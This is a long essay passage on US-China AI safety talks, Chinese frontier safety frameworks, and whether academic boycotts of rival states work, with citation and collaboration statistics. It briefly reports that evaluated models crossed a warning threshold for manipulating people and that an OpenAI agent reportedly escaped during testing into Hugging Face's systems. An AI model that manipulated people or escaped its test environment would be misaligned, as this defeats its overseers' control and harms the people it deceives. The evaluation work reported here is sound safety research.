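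China's negotiators had noticed the same gap. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by 玉渊谭天, a commentary outlet linked to Chinese state television, lists topics for the November meeting. The first is a common way of classifying risks, since the two sides could not coordinate if they defined a "major risk" differently. After three years of statements by scientists, officials still had to settle what the word "risk" covered. The list also includes rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a government that fails to report one.

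By 17 November neither government had announced a date for the meeting. The Tsinghua centre had specifically advised against new technology restrictions just before the talks, but on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips again. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that AI should not launch major military action without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If China confirms this, it would go well beyond the nuclear agreement of 2024. At the same gathering Trump opposed global rules on AI, while Xi called for US-Chinese coordination on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

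### Did Chinese laboratories adopt Western norms?

Western companies began publishing frontier safety frameworks in late 2023. These documents state which dangerous abilities a company will test for and what it will do if a model has them. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an association of leading AI companies, traces them to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Chinese versions came later:

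- In December 2024 the AI Industry Alliance of China coordinated a set of voluntary safety commitments. China Daily puts the number of companies at 17.
- In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute with state backing, published a risk management framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, then applied it to recent models.
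- In September 2025 a standards committee published the second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which advises developers on risks from design to use.

Chen and colleagues ran tests very similar to Western ones. They checked whether models helped with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, and whether models deceived people, copied themselves or carried out AI research without supervision. For each danger they set a yellow line as an early warning and a red line to mark an intolerable level. No model they tested crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuading and manipulating people.

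One explanation is that contact with Western researchers brought these ideas to China. A competing explanation is that the Chinese state had its own reasons to want control over AI, which it certainly did. Regulators were already requiring companies to assess the safety of public chatbots in August 2023, before the Bletchley summit and the first international dialogue. Their main concern was what chatbots might say to Chinese users, a concern they did not get from Western conferences.

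But a government worried about political speech does not need a test for whether a model can copy itself. The ideas of testing for self-copying and for deception came from Western companies and evaluators, who had published them before the Shanghai laboratory took them up. So the content of the framework very probably came from abroad, while the willingness to have one was at least partly domestic. The term "red line" doesn't show whether the framework's origin was foreign or domestic. The scientists in Beijing used it in 2024, but Chinese officials had long used it for limits on pollution and on building over farmland.

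It is harder to say whether the ideas needed personal contact or only an internet connection. The best evidence that they needed contact is Concordia AI, whose staff work closely with people on both sides. At least one of them co-wrote *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) with researchers from Oxford, MIT and Stanford. Someone who knows both groups can explain which parts of a Western framework its own authors take seriously. China's safety institute is evidence against the need for contact, since China set it up without ever belonging to the network. Leaving China out may even have encouraged this, if Beijing wanted an institute of its own to deal with the members' institutes.

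The Chinese documents also cover the cheaper norms, such as publishing a framework and running tests, which cost a laboratory little and improve its reputation. Delaying a profitable model costs much more. The 17 companies' commitments are voluntary, and neither they nor the Shanghai tests are evidence that any company has held a model back. Shanghai AI Laboratory is also not one of the commercial developers whose models most people use.

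### Which topics can rivals discuss safely?

Bucknall and colleagues, 22 researchers mostly at Western universities and institutes, identify four dangers when rival states work together on AI safety. Joint work could unintentionally make AI more powerful everywhere, help the rival catch up, or reveal secrets about other technologies, such as the weak points of a power grid. It could also let a partner do deliberate harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software. Training on human feedback is their example of the first danger, because it made models both safer and more capable.

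They then judged four areas of research against these dangers:

| Area | Example | Main difficulty | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a company used to train a model | Inspectors may see more than they came to check | Easier |
| Protocols | Agreeing on what counts as an AI incident | Governments may bend standards to suit their own industries | Easier |
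| Infrastructure | Sharing computers or testing software | The same tools can also help build stronger AI | Harder |
| Evaluations | Testing whether a model could help make a biological weapon | A good test may depend on secret knowledge | Harder |

An evaluator tries to discover something new, such as which data a developer used to train a model, while a verifier only checks a claim the developer has already made, such as that it used one particular dataset. Verification gives away less information, as long as both sides agree in advance what the verifier may look at. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries photographed each other's territory from the air, but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. To guard against backdoors, they suggest developing verification tools in public and paying outsiders to find flaws.

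Protocols are easier to share because they mostly contain what everybody already knows. The United States took a greater risk in the early 1960s by giving the Soviet Union the basic designs of locks that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. American officials could do this because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for them too, and because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

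The Tsinghua centre ranks subjects differently because it considers what governments would agree to rather than what would leak. It puts misuse by criminals and terrorists first, starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Neither government wants such groups to have these abilities. But both governments hold the most secrets on these subjects, so Bucknall and colleagues would expect joint testing to be difficult there.

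The two rankings are compatible if the governments discuss the consequences of an attack but not the methods. They can agree on which hospitals and power stations nobody should attack, or warn each other that a model has escaped, without explaining how to break into anything. The Tsinghua centre suggests such a list of protected infrastructure, along with a voluntary list of unacceptable uses of AI in cyberspace. It also cites reports that an OpenAI agent escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that an open model from Zhipu AI helped to contain it. If those reports are right, a Chinese laboratory's published work has already helped with an American accident, without any agreement between the two governments.

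Much of the research in the easier areas is already open. Conference papers routinely cover watermarks that identify AI-generated images, methods for auditing a model and ways of proving what hardware a company used, and Chinese and American researchers can discuss these without revealing anything sensitive. Tests that depend on secrets would not appear on a public programme anyway. But safety papers are a small part of what a conference like NeurIPS presents, and the same researchers can also learn there how to make models stronger.

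## What is the case for excluding a rival, and do later boycotts support it?

Some people in Washington think the risk of helping China build stronger AI is reason enough to limit contact with Chinese researchers. The fullest version of their argument comes from the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, whose Republican majority published several reports in 2025. The reports deal with joint papers, students and university partnerships, but the reasoning applies to conferences too.

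### Keeping knowledge from a rival's army and police

According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), its report *Fox in the Henhouse* identified more than 1,400 publications that had US Defense Department funding and Chinese partners, about 800 of them written directly with Chinese defence organisations. An Associated Press story in The Independent, *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* (2025), adds that the projects fell within two years and that the US government had already blacklisted many of the Chinese institutes. The committee's *In New Report, Moolenaar and Walberg Identify More University Partnerships* (2025) quotes its chairman, John Moolenaar, as saying that American universities should "never be a pipeline for the Chinese Communist Party's military ambitions".

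The committee's headline figure of $2.5 billion is what the Pentagon spent on the projects, not the amount that reached China. A count of joint papers also doesn't measure how much the Chinese co-authors learned beyond what was published. But collaborators do learn things that are never published, such as which approaches failed. The argument for exclusion is therefore strong for a joint laboratory, weak for a published paper, and somewhere in between for a conference, which has both open papers and private conversations.

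The police version of the argument is easier to apply to AI conferences. SenseTime and Megvii are Chinese companies that have published a great deal of research on recognising faces and objects in images. The US government put them on its Entity List in 2019 because it linked them to the surveillance of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. A reviewer who helps such a company improve a paper on tracking people across cameras is advising a supplier of that surveillance technology. The best reply is that the paper would be just as useful to the police if a student in Zurich had written it. If the problem is research on tracking people, a rule restricting that research would cover more of it than excluding particular authors.

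In *From Ph.D. to PLA*, the House Select Committee on the CCP also accuses the Biden administration of failing to enforce an executive order against Chinese nationals who do military-linked research, and complains that American taxpayers fund doctorates for students with such links. Someone who thinks this way will see a conference as a place where a rival can recruit and hear about unpublished work.

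But recruiting works in both directions, and America has usually gained more from it. Its AI companies employ many researchers who grew up in China, and conferences are one of the places where companies and researchers meet. Employers can also tell their staff not to discuss unpublished work in casual conversation at conferences, which protects it from everyone and doesn't require guessing who each listener works for.

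### Can a conference share only the safety work?

If the danger lies in capability research, a natural compromise is to share safety research and keep the rest back. The difficulty, as Bucknall and colleagues warn, is that safety work can also make AI stronger or easier to put to use, as training on human feedback did. There are several routes from one to the other:

- **Reliability sells.** A model that follows instructions and doesn't make things up is safer, and it is also a better product or a better military planning tool.
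- **Tests become targets.** To find out whether a model can break into computers, an evaluator has to write good hacking problems and coax the model into doing its best on them. A developer can train on the same problems.
- **Safeguards permit deployment.** A company that can monitor a risky model well enough may release it, where otherwise it would have held it back.
- **Refusal is general.** The methods that teach a chatbot not to explain nerve gas can also teach it not to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre.

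*Topics for Track IIs*, from the American AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends sharing only methods with low "capabilities externalities", meaning those that do little to make models more powerful in general. It suggests methods for keeping groups of AI systems safe when they interact, methods for stopping a system from seeking too much influence, and anomaly detection, which flags a system that starts behaving strangely. These are sensible choices, but anomaly detection is also a standard tool for picking out people who behave strangely on camera, so a method can pass the capabilities test and still be useful to the police.

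A diplomat planning a meeting of thirty people can work through these problems topic by topic, but that isn't possible for a conference with several thousand papers. Somebody would have to judge the side effects of each paper, often before anyone knows what those effects are.

The difficulty is less serious for work that will be public anyway. A published method mostly advances everybody, so the leading country keeps its lead even though the technology moves faster. Excluding Chinese authors from the conference would change very little, so an objection to this faster progress is an objection to publishing the method at all. Bucknall and colleagues also think that shared testing software would add little to the large stock of AI tools already available. And a good safety method benefits other countries when a rival uses it, because an accident in a rival's laboratory can hurt people everywhere.

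### Refusing to lend a good name

In early October 2026 a Russian drone hit the headquarters of Ukraine's National Academy of Sciences and killed two of its staff, Valerii Kotenko and Nataliia Bukalo. The next day, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, the academy asked scientists abroad not to restore or legitimise institutional ties with Russian science for as long as Russia wages war on Ukraine. This is an argument about honour, and it holds whether or not Moscow notices, because a scientific body that welcomes an institution as a normal partner publicly endorses it as one.

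*Science vs Propaganda* (2024), written at Sumy State University in Ukraine, near the Russian border, documents how Russian institutions use international journals, databases and organisations to make the annexation of Ukrainian land look settled. A journal that prints an address in Crimea as "Russia" takes Russia's side on the border, even if its editors don't intend to.

The US House Select Committee on the CCP makes a similar charge about China in *Joint Institutes, Divided Loyalties* (2025), accusing American universities of partnerships that serve the Chinese state's "Military and Repression". +972 Magazine, a left-wing Israeli outlet that opposes the occupation, makes the charge against a university in its own country. *Tel Aviv University bemoans boycotts* (2026) points out that the university complains of boycotts while hiring a former senior official of the Mossad, Israel's foreign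 intelligence service, and hosting an international arms conference.

Critics reply that the people who lose their places are rarely those who did the harm. Foreign colleagues tell the Ukrainian campaigners that the Russian army, not Russian scientists, drops the bombs. In *A Science4Peace initiative*, Ali, Barone and colleagues (2024), physicists in the Science4Peace group, say that banning scientists from joint work goes against the traditions and the very understanding of science. This reply is good against bans on nationals but much weaker against bans on institutions, because a university that chooses to design weapons or run a joint laboratory with a police ministry is responsible for that choice and can reverse it.

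It also matters whether the excluder holds its friends to the same standard. American universities routinely take Pentagon money for weapons research, so a Chinese scientist may reasonably suspect that the real objection is to which country's military the work serves. The Allied academies of 1919 were open to the same suspicion because they had run gas laboratories themselves. A venue could avoid the charge of a double standard by naming the conduct it objects to, such as building systems to identify people by ethnicity, and refusing anyone who engages in it. In 2024 the journal *Molecular Genetics & Genomic Medicine* did something close to this when it retracted 18 papers by Chinese authors over doubts about whether the people whose DNA they used, some of them Uyghurs and Tibetans, had freely consented.

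### Is the rival's safety talk sincere?

Some Americans doubt that China wants AI safety at all. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, subtitled its *AI Dialogue with China* "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything". Navies could once count each other's tonnage, but AI offers nothing comparable to count, so a government that signs a binding promise may be the only one keeping it. The think tank also criticizes Beijing for sending diplomats, not engineers, to the first official talks. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, also saw the delegation at the time as a sign that Beijing cared more about its relationship with Washington than about AI safety.

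Chinese developers' poor record of publishing safety tests gives the doubters some support. A September 2026 column in Jewish World Review reports that five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with a model over the past year, while the other five had published none.

Many Chinese observers have a matching suspicion of the United States. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* reports that some of them think America asks for guardrails when its lead is small and uses pressure when its lead is large. They also think a country truly afraid of its own models would start by regulating them. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, notes a recent opinion piece in Chinese state media that accuses the United States of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Every new exclusion makes that accusation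 easier to believe. The Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua fears a cycle of restrictions and reprisals that could wreck the official talks.

Even if Beijing is entirely insincere, it's hard to see how this supports closing conferences. Insincerity is a reason to be careful with treaties, but people who attend a conference sign nothing on behalf of their government. R Street complained that China sent the wrong people, and the right people, the engineers, are the ones who go to NeurIPS. An American who talks to them for an hour about how they test their models will learn more than a negotiator could about whether the published policies mean anything.

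### Does exclusion give leverage?

All the arguments so far could hold even if exclusion changed nobody's behaviour, but the argument from leverage depends on the excluded country, or its scientists, giving way in order to get back in. The boycott of the 1920s is a discouraging precedent, since few German scientists gave the Allies what they wanted. Three later boycotts provide more evidence.

#### South Africa

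From the early 1960s until about 1990, scholars, publishers and governments in many countries boycotted South African academics to force an end to apartheid, the system of white rule. The African National Congress (ANC), the main movement against apartheid, and UN agencies supported the boycott. Japan, India, Finland and the Soviet Union routinely denied visas to South Africans. Trinity College Dublin threatened to dismiss staff who collaborated with them. University Microfilms, an American company, stopped sending dissertations to South Africa.

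*The Academic Boycott of South Africa* (Lancaster and Haricombe, 2016) reports a survey of a random sample of academics at 21 South African universities in 1990 and 1991, to which 513 replied. About 57 per cent had felt some effect. The most common effects were foreign scholars refusing to visit (155 people) and trouble getting books and other materials (153). Only 76 (15 per cent) said a foreign conference had turned them away, 48 reported problems with collaborators, and 31 had manuscripts rejected. These numbers are probably too low, because some people had stopped applying to conferences or submitting to certain journals. But most found a way around the boycott, often through a third party in a friendlier country, and called it an irritation more than an obstacle. Lancaster and Haricombe conclude that the boycott was more a symbolic gesture than an effective agent of change.

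Apartheid ended between 1990 and 1994, but the government also faced uprisings at home, foreign banks that stopped renewing its loans in 1985, trade sanctions and the end of the Cold War. It would be very surprising if inconveniencing professors had mattered much by comparison. The academic boycott may have added to white South Africans' feeling that the world had rejected them, but nobody has measured that. People in the survey felt isolated and unjustly treated, which doesn't show that the boycott persuaded them.

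The boycott also harmed the wrong people. Academics at the English-speaking universities, home to many of apartheid's white critics, reported more effects than those at Afrikaans-speaking ones, presumably because they had more foreign contacts to lose. Baruch Kimmerling, a sociologist at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem, believed the boycott had damaged progressive forces and slowed South Africa's democratisation, according to Times Higher Education's *Moral? Maybe. Double edged? No doubt*.

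UCU Commons' *Universities, solidarity and international boycotts* recounts that the boycott of South Africa had become selective in practice by the late 1980s. One supporter quoted in Connexions' *Academic boycott of South Africa* wanted foreign academics to reward places like the University of the Western Cape, "which stuck their necks out". The selective boycott gave universities a way to escape it through their own actions, which the 1919 clause never did. Opponents thought it made political opinions a condition of academic life, and supporters of a full boycott thought it unworkable.

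#### Russia since 2022

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments and research bodies mostly cut ties with Russian institutions but not with individual researchers. Germany suspended all official scientific cooperation, and the French research agency CNRS stopped new projects, but most journals kept accepting Russian papers. Two days after the invasion, the International Mathematical Union moved its 2022 congress from St Petersburg to an online format in which Russian mathematicians could still take part. By contrast, the 1920 congress in Strasbourg excluded German mathematicians themselves.

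The demands were less clear than the measures. Ukraine wanted Russia to withdraw, and many institutions tied the suspension to the war. But when the European Union announced its sanctions, Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said one aim was to erode Russia's economic base and end "any prospect to modernise it". That aim is denial, and Russian physicists could not satisfy it by making concessions.

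The figures below come, in order, from Science|Business' *Russian researchers disappear from academic conferences as isolation bites* (2023); Times Higher Education's *Is collaboration with Russia really declining?* (two rows); Ding (2026), in *Frontlines and faultlines*; and *Evolution of bilateral and multilateral collaboration of EU-14 countries across disciplines, 2010-2024* (2026).

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
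|---|---|---|
| Conference papers with a Russia-based author | about 35,000 (2021) | about 20,000 (2022) |
| Russian papers in indexed journals, one month | 6,265 (January 2022) | 3,282 (two years on) |
| Share of Russian papers with a foreign co-author | 37 to 47 per cent (2022) | about 40 per cent |
| Western and Northern Europe's share of the foreign ties of scholars who stayed in Russia | 35 per cent (2021) | 30 per cent (2023) |
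| Rate of multilateral collaboration with Russia in physics and astronomy, nine EU countries | 16.9 per cent (2021) | 14.8 per cent (2024) |

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *The influence of geopolitics on research activity and international collaboration in science*, conclude that foreign scientists did not shun Russian ones, because the share of joint papers held steady. They attribute the collapse in output mainly to causes inside Russia, such as repression and emigration. In a summary for the LSE (2024), they add that Russia's share of world papers had been falling since 2019. One of the four used to work for the Russian science ministry, though the figures are public.

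That conclusion goes a little too far. If about 40 per cent of Russian papers had foreign co-authors in both months, the number of these joint papers fell from roughly 2,500 to 1,300. The steady share only means that joint papers and purely Russian ones fell at the same rate. Something inside Russia could have caused both declines, but so could a shortage of Western equipment and reagents, which many Russian laboratories reported.

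To see who Russia works with, Zhang and colleagues use a measure of relative intensity:

$$\mathrm{RIC}(X,Y)=\frac{C_{XY}/C_X}{(C_Y-C_{XY})/(T-C_X)}$$

Here $C_{XY}$ is the number of collaborations between countries $X$ and $Y$, $C_X$ and $C_Y$ are each country's total, and $T$ is the total for the whole network. The numerator is $Y$'s share of $X$'s collaborations and the denominator is its share of everybody else's, so a value above 1 means that the two countries collaborate more than expected. Russia's intensity with Germany and the United States had been declining for years, while its intensity with China and India had been rising, and the war did not change either trend much.

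Ding's longer series also shows that Western and Northern Europe's share was falling before the invasion. It was 41 per cent in 2013, and about half of the total fall came before 2022, though the yearly pace then more than tripled. East and Southeast Asia's share rose from 5 to 13 per cent over the decade. Ding warns that the results don't prove cause. Science|Business' *China becomes Russia's biggest collaborator after war decimates science ties* dates China's move into first place to 2023. But the Clarivate figures in Times Higher Education's *Russian research 'increasingly isolated' amid Ukraine war* put China at 7.1 per cent of Russian collaborations in 2021 and 7.4 per cent in 2023, so China moved into first place mostly because other countries' shares fell.

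The drop in conference papers is the most striking figure and the hardest to attribute to a boycott. Russian scientists could no longer fly direct to Europe or use their credit cards there, and visas became hard to get. The Russian ministry stopped counting conference attendance when it assessed scientists, much as China's scientific association did with NeurIPS papers in 2026. Russian prosecutors also charged several researchers with treason. Colleagues of one, the hypersonics specialist Anatoly Maslov, said he had only spoken at international conferences and joined international projects. Fear of prosecution would keep many scientists away from foreign conferences even without a boycott.

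Particle physics is the exception, because exclusion clearly had an effect there. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, announced in June 2022 that it would let its agreements with Russia lapse in 2024, hoping the war would be over by then. The war continued, and CERN let them lapse. Russia had ranked between fifth and seventh among the countries publishing with CERN, and by 2023 it was sixteenth. Zhang and colleagues explain this by which side depended on the other. Russian particle physicists relied on expensive foreign machines that could run without them, whereas NASA, which needs Russia for the International Space Station, kept up its joint astronomy papers. Europe has likewise kept Russia in ITER, the fusion reactor under construction in France, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (2026) describes.

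More than four years on, Russia is still at war, and nobody credits scientific sanctions with changing its conduct. Alexander Glazov, a physicist at the German laboratory DESY, writes in *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (2023) that the sanctions have had many bad effects and little benefit, and that most Russian scientists oppose the war. If he is right, most of those scientists already agreed with the demand to end the war but lacked the power to meet it. Many of those who could leave did. Ding counts more than 5,500 who moved from Russia to institutions abroad in 2023 alone, many of them to the United States and Germany. Their departure may have weakened Russia more than any conference closed to Russians, and it depended on other countries letting them in.

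#### Israel

Since the war in Gaza began in October 2023, European universities have cut ties with Israeli ones on a larger scale than in any earlier campaign. IsraelValley's *Boycott académique d'Israël par seulement 6 % des 900 établissements* (2026) counts 48 of about 900 European institutions with a full or partial boycott by August 2025.

Boycotts of Israeli academia officially target institutions. Ghent University ended all institutional collaborations with Israeli universities and research institutes in 2024. Science|Business' *German research organisations criticise 'discriminatory' Israel boycotts* (2024) reports that the University of Valencia refused new agreements until Israel ended what the university called "crimes against humanity", and that Spanish universities together said they would review ties with any Israeli university that had not committed to peace and international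 humanitarian law. The Spanish universities' demand is unusual because a university could meet it by itself. In practice, boycotts harm individuals too. In The Jerusalem Post's *Scholar Ofek Reimer says boycotts on Israeli academics are demoralizing*, Reimer, an Israeli scholar, describes a "silent boycott" in which invitations never arrive and organisers cancel talks for supposedly bureaucratic reasons.

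The best evidence that the boycott hurts comes from Israel's research universities, which run a task force against it. In VERA's *The Academic Boycott* (2026), the task force reports that nearly a quarter of recent complaints concerned Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, up from about a tenth six months earlier. It calls Horizon a vulnerable pressure point and admits that new partnerships in Asia cannot replace it. The task force has an interest in raising alarm, and it counts complaints, not lost grants. Still, the universities would have no reason to exaggerate their vulnerability to their own government unless they feared losing the programme.

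But the task force asks the government to fight the boycott. It lists the policies that have angered Europeans, including those in the West Bank, but does not ask the government to change any of them. *Inside the Israeli campaign to derail European university boycotts* (Maggiore, Maltepioti et al., 2026) describes a network of lawyers, academics and state officials who work to stop boycotts across Europe. Meanwhile, Tel Aviv University has moved closer to the arms industry. The ceasefire of October 2025 resulted from American-led negotiations, and VERA found that existing boycotts did not ease afterwards. Many boycotters had wanted more than a ceasefire, so they had reason to continue, but an Israeli professor might understandably conclude that nothing would satisfy them.

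Israeli academics also make the argument that Kimmerling made about South Africa, that boycotters would find the most sympathy in the universities (Harpin, 2026, *Academic boycotts target sector most supportive of Palestinian rights, Israeli professors warn*). The dispute continues, and Israel's place in the next Horizon programme, which starts in 2028, may be the first real test of whether the threat of exclusion influences a government.

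### When does exclusion work?

Exclusion had its clearest effect in particle physics, where the excluded side needed something expensive that only the excluders owned, and the excluders could manage without the excluded side. South Africa, Russia and Israel are all in a weak position in this respect. In 2020, American co-authors appeared on 36 per cent of Russia's internationally co-authored medical papers, while Russians appeared on 1.4 per cent of America's, according to CISRus' *The Science of International Collaboration* (2023). Despite this imbalance, cutting ties changed what Russian scientists could do but had no visible influence on their government.

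China's position is very different. King's College London's *Stumbling bear, soaring dragon* (2022) contrasted Russia's shrinking weight in world science with China's growing one, and Global Neighbours (2025) finds that China now publishes more in the natural sciences than any other country and also leads in high-quality papers. Papers that Chinese scientists write with foreigners have been declining since at least 2020. These tend to be very good papers, so the separation is already hurting research on both sides. If China needs anything in AI that it can't easily replace, it is advanced chips, which conferences don't control.

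Besides scarcity, a successful boycott requires that the excluded people can do what the excluders ask and know that doing it will get them back in. Spanish universities and the selective boycott of South Africa came closest to meeting these two conditions. A rule requiring a Chinese laboratory to publish its safety tests before presenting at a conference would meet both, but a ban on Chinese laboratories until Beijing changes its policy in Xinjiang would meet neither. Support from inside the target country also helps. The ANC asked for the boycott of South Africa, while no movement of comparable weight in China is asking foreigners to exclude Chinese scientists.

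Of the cases here, the China Computer Federation most clearly got what it wanted by threatening a boycott. It objected to a single NeurIPS rule, which the organisers could change quickly, and NeurIPS could not easily do without its Chinese authors and reviewers.

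## How far does the comparison with the 1920s hold, and what does it imply for conference rules?

The China Computer Federation's threat worked because NeurIPS needed Chinese researchers, just as the Allied congresses had needed German ones. China employed 41 per cent of the top AI researchers in 2025, more than any other country, according to *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026). Before 1914, German scientists had won a similar share of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry. The two cases differ in most other ways.

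| | Boycott of German science | AI conferences today | How good a guide are the 1920s? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | After a war that had already broken contact | During a rivalry, with contact continuing | Worse |
| Who excludes | Academies, by their own vote | Mostly organisers and officials applying the law | Worse for legal bans, good for rules organisers add |
| Weight of the excluded side | The leading scientific country | One of the two leading AI countries | Good |
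| Access to papers | Printed journals sent by post | Mostly free online at once | Worse |
| Where frontier work happens | Universities, which published it | Increasingly companies, which publish less | Worse |
| Aim | Punishment and displacement | Mainly security | Worse for whether a ban works, good for its side effects |

### Comparing the two cases

By 1919, four years of war had stopped most Allied and German scientists from meeting. A ban on Chinese researchers today would cut ties that are still active, so the losses during the boycott may understate the immediate loss from a ban. The 1920s are even less useful for predicting how a ban would end. The Allies' bitterness faded, and the Locarno treaties gave the last holdouts a reason to relent. By contrast, people who want to keep AI knowledge from China seem to find their case stronger as Chinese AI improves.

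The academies could end the boycott by voting, and eventually they did. The NeurIPS Foundation cannot vote to repeal US sanctions, so anyone trying to end exclusion today, as Lorentz did then, would have to persuade the Treasury or Congress. But organisers still choose how broadly to interpret the law, and researchers can influence that choice. In 2026 researchers refused to review for NeurIPS, much as Hardy and Veblen had refused to go to Toronto, and the organisers gave way within days.

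China's share of computer science articles in leading journals rose from 2.4 per cent in 2000 to 42.5 per cent in 2021, according to *Paper tiger?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2025), a study of 3.75 million articles. The Allies found that a congress without the strongest country was hard to defend as international, and AI organisers should expect the same if they exclude China. But unlike Germany, whose academies were poor and failed to build a rival organisation, China has the money and researchers to run large conferences of its own.

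A conference ban matters less for research now that frontier work has moved into companies. A physicist at Göttingen in the 1920s published his best results, but a company that finds a better way to train its strongest model may keep it secret, so a ban neither protects that method nor deprives a rival of it. The safety norms that matter most also depend on companies, because their executives decide when to release a model. Those executives may never see a NeurIPS checklist, even though their staff go to conferences.

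Many of the Allied academies wanted the Germans to repent, but officials who want to limit China's military AI only need Chinese researchers to know less. A security ban could work even against people who resent it, so German defiance is weak evidence about whether one would. The resentment would still do harm, since Landau would probably have stopped sending his papers to his French colleagues even if the boycott had been better justified. Picard's other aim, ending German dominance, is closer to the American wish to stay ahead of China. The Allies gave up some of their own research in pursuing that aim.

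### Does a ban matter when papers are free online?

German journals took months to reach Harvard in the early 1920s, but engineers in California can now read a Beijing laboratory's paper the day it is posted. If the boycott did harm by delaying journals, a conference ban today should do almost no damage.

Iaria and colleagues answer that the hard part today is finding the important papers among the millions published every year, but their data end in 1930 and can't be used to test this. The tension between the United States and China since 2016 is a better test, because Chinese and American scientists could still read each other's papers throughout.

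#### Chinese scientists cited less American work

*Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and two colleagues, 2024) uses the method of the 1920s study. For 2.1 million papers that teams based in China published between 2011 and 2019, it compares the share of references to American papers with the share to British ones. Britain serves as the control because its research resembles America's but its relations with China did not worsen in the same way.

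From 2016 the American share of Chinese teams' references fell by 1.4 percentage points relative to the British share, or about 6.5 per cent of its usual level. Among references to the newest and most cited research, which scientists most need in order to keep up, it fell by 3.2 points. This larger fall suggests that Chinese teams were losing touch with American research and not just declining to cite it.

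The effect is real but small. During the boycott, the share of scientists' recent references that went to work from outside their camp was about 14 percentage points lower than before the war. The comparable drop for Chinese teams after 2016 is 1.4 points. The objection that papers are free online therefore has considerable merit.

Even the small effect may partly reflect China's own progress. Chinese teams cited American papers more than five times as often as British ones. If better Chinese research had replaced both in the same proportion, by about 8 per cent, the American share would have fallen by more percentage points, producing the same estimate. But Chinese science was also growing quickly before 2016, and the American and British shares moved in parallel until then, which is evidence against this explanation.

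American citations to Chinese papers did not change, but this is only limited reassurance because there were so few to begin with. Chinese work made up under 2 per cent of the references in American and British papers, while American work made up about 21 per cent of the references in Chinese ones.

#### Losing co-authors did more harm than losing papers

Flynn and colleagues also found no statistically significant drop by 2019 in the output of researchers in China who had relied on American work, compared with those who had relied on British work. The losses were among ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States, the people best placed to explain each country's work to the other. They published 8 to 11 per cent less, were 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing altogether, and cited less research from China.

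Official policy explains only part of this. The changes began before the main restrictions, and they also affected ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries and people with Chinese surnames and Western first names, who were probably American-born. Flynn and colleagues attribute most of the effect to fear and perceived hostility.

*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) studies how the China Initiative affected Chinese scientists who had worked with Americans, not just read their papers. The initiative was a US Justice Department programme that ran from November 2018 to early 2022. Its stated purpose was to stop economic espionage, but many of its cases were about researchers who had not disclosed Chinese affiliations or income. The paper compares Chinese researchers who had American but no European co-authors with those who had European but no American co-authors.

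After 2018, citations to the first group's work fell by 6 per cent relative to the second group, and the number of its papers in top journals fell by about 9 per cent. The most productive researchers lost the most. If every American co-author had contributed an equal share to a paper, the loss would have been about a quarter as large. It looks more as if each joint paper had depended on the American taking part.

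Applied to the whole country, the estimate implies that Chinese researchers published about 60,000 top-journal papers in 2021 instead of 72,000, though their total output fell by only 4 per cent. This rough calculation applies results from a selected group to everybody else, and Aghion and colleagues acknowledge that another study with a similar design found a considerably smaller effect. Even by their figures, China's output of top papers kept rising.

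The two studies together suggest that scientists can cope with a rival country's hostility if they need only its papers, but suffer if they need to work with its scientists. Conferences fall somewhere in between, because a week in the same building is far less than a joint project, but people do find co-authors there. Neither study measured a conference ban, which would presumably do less harm than years of investigations, visa trouble and public hostility. The effect in AI may be smaller still, because both studies cover many fields in which papers are less often free to read.

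#### Free papers still go unread

Access doesn't guarantee readers, as the research on *home bias* shows. Home bias is the tendency of scientists to cite their own country's work more than its size would predict. Qiu and colleagues define it for country $i$ as:

$$\mathrm{bias}_i=\frac{c_{ii}}{\sum_j c_{ij}}-\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is the number of citations that country $i$'s papers receive from country $j$, and $p_i$ is the number of papers country $i$ publishes. Of the citations to Chinese papers in top journals, 57.2 per cent came from China, which published about 15 per cent of the world's papers. The difference is China's home bias, 42.3 per cent, by far the largest of any country. The American home bias is 15.9 per cent. Correcting for home bias moves China from second place in total citations to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

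A high score can mean that Chinese scientists cite each other too much or that foreigners overlook them, and the formula cannot distinguish the two. Other evidence suggests that foreigners do overlook them. *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants?* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2022) found that Chinese chemistry papers received half as many American citations as chemistry papers from other countries, before adjustment for differences between the papers. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examined 39 million papers from all fields and found that American scientists showed almost no tendency to cite Chinese research, while Chinese scientists cited American research far more.

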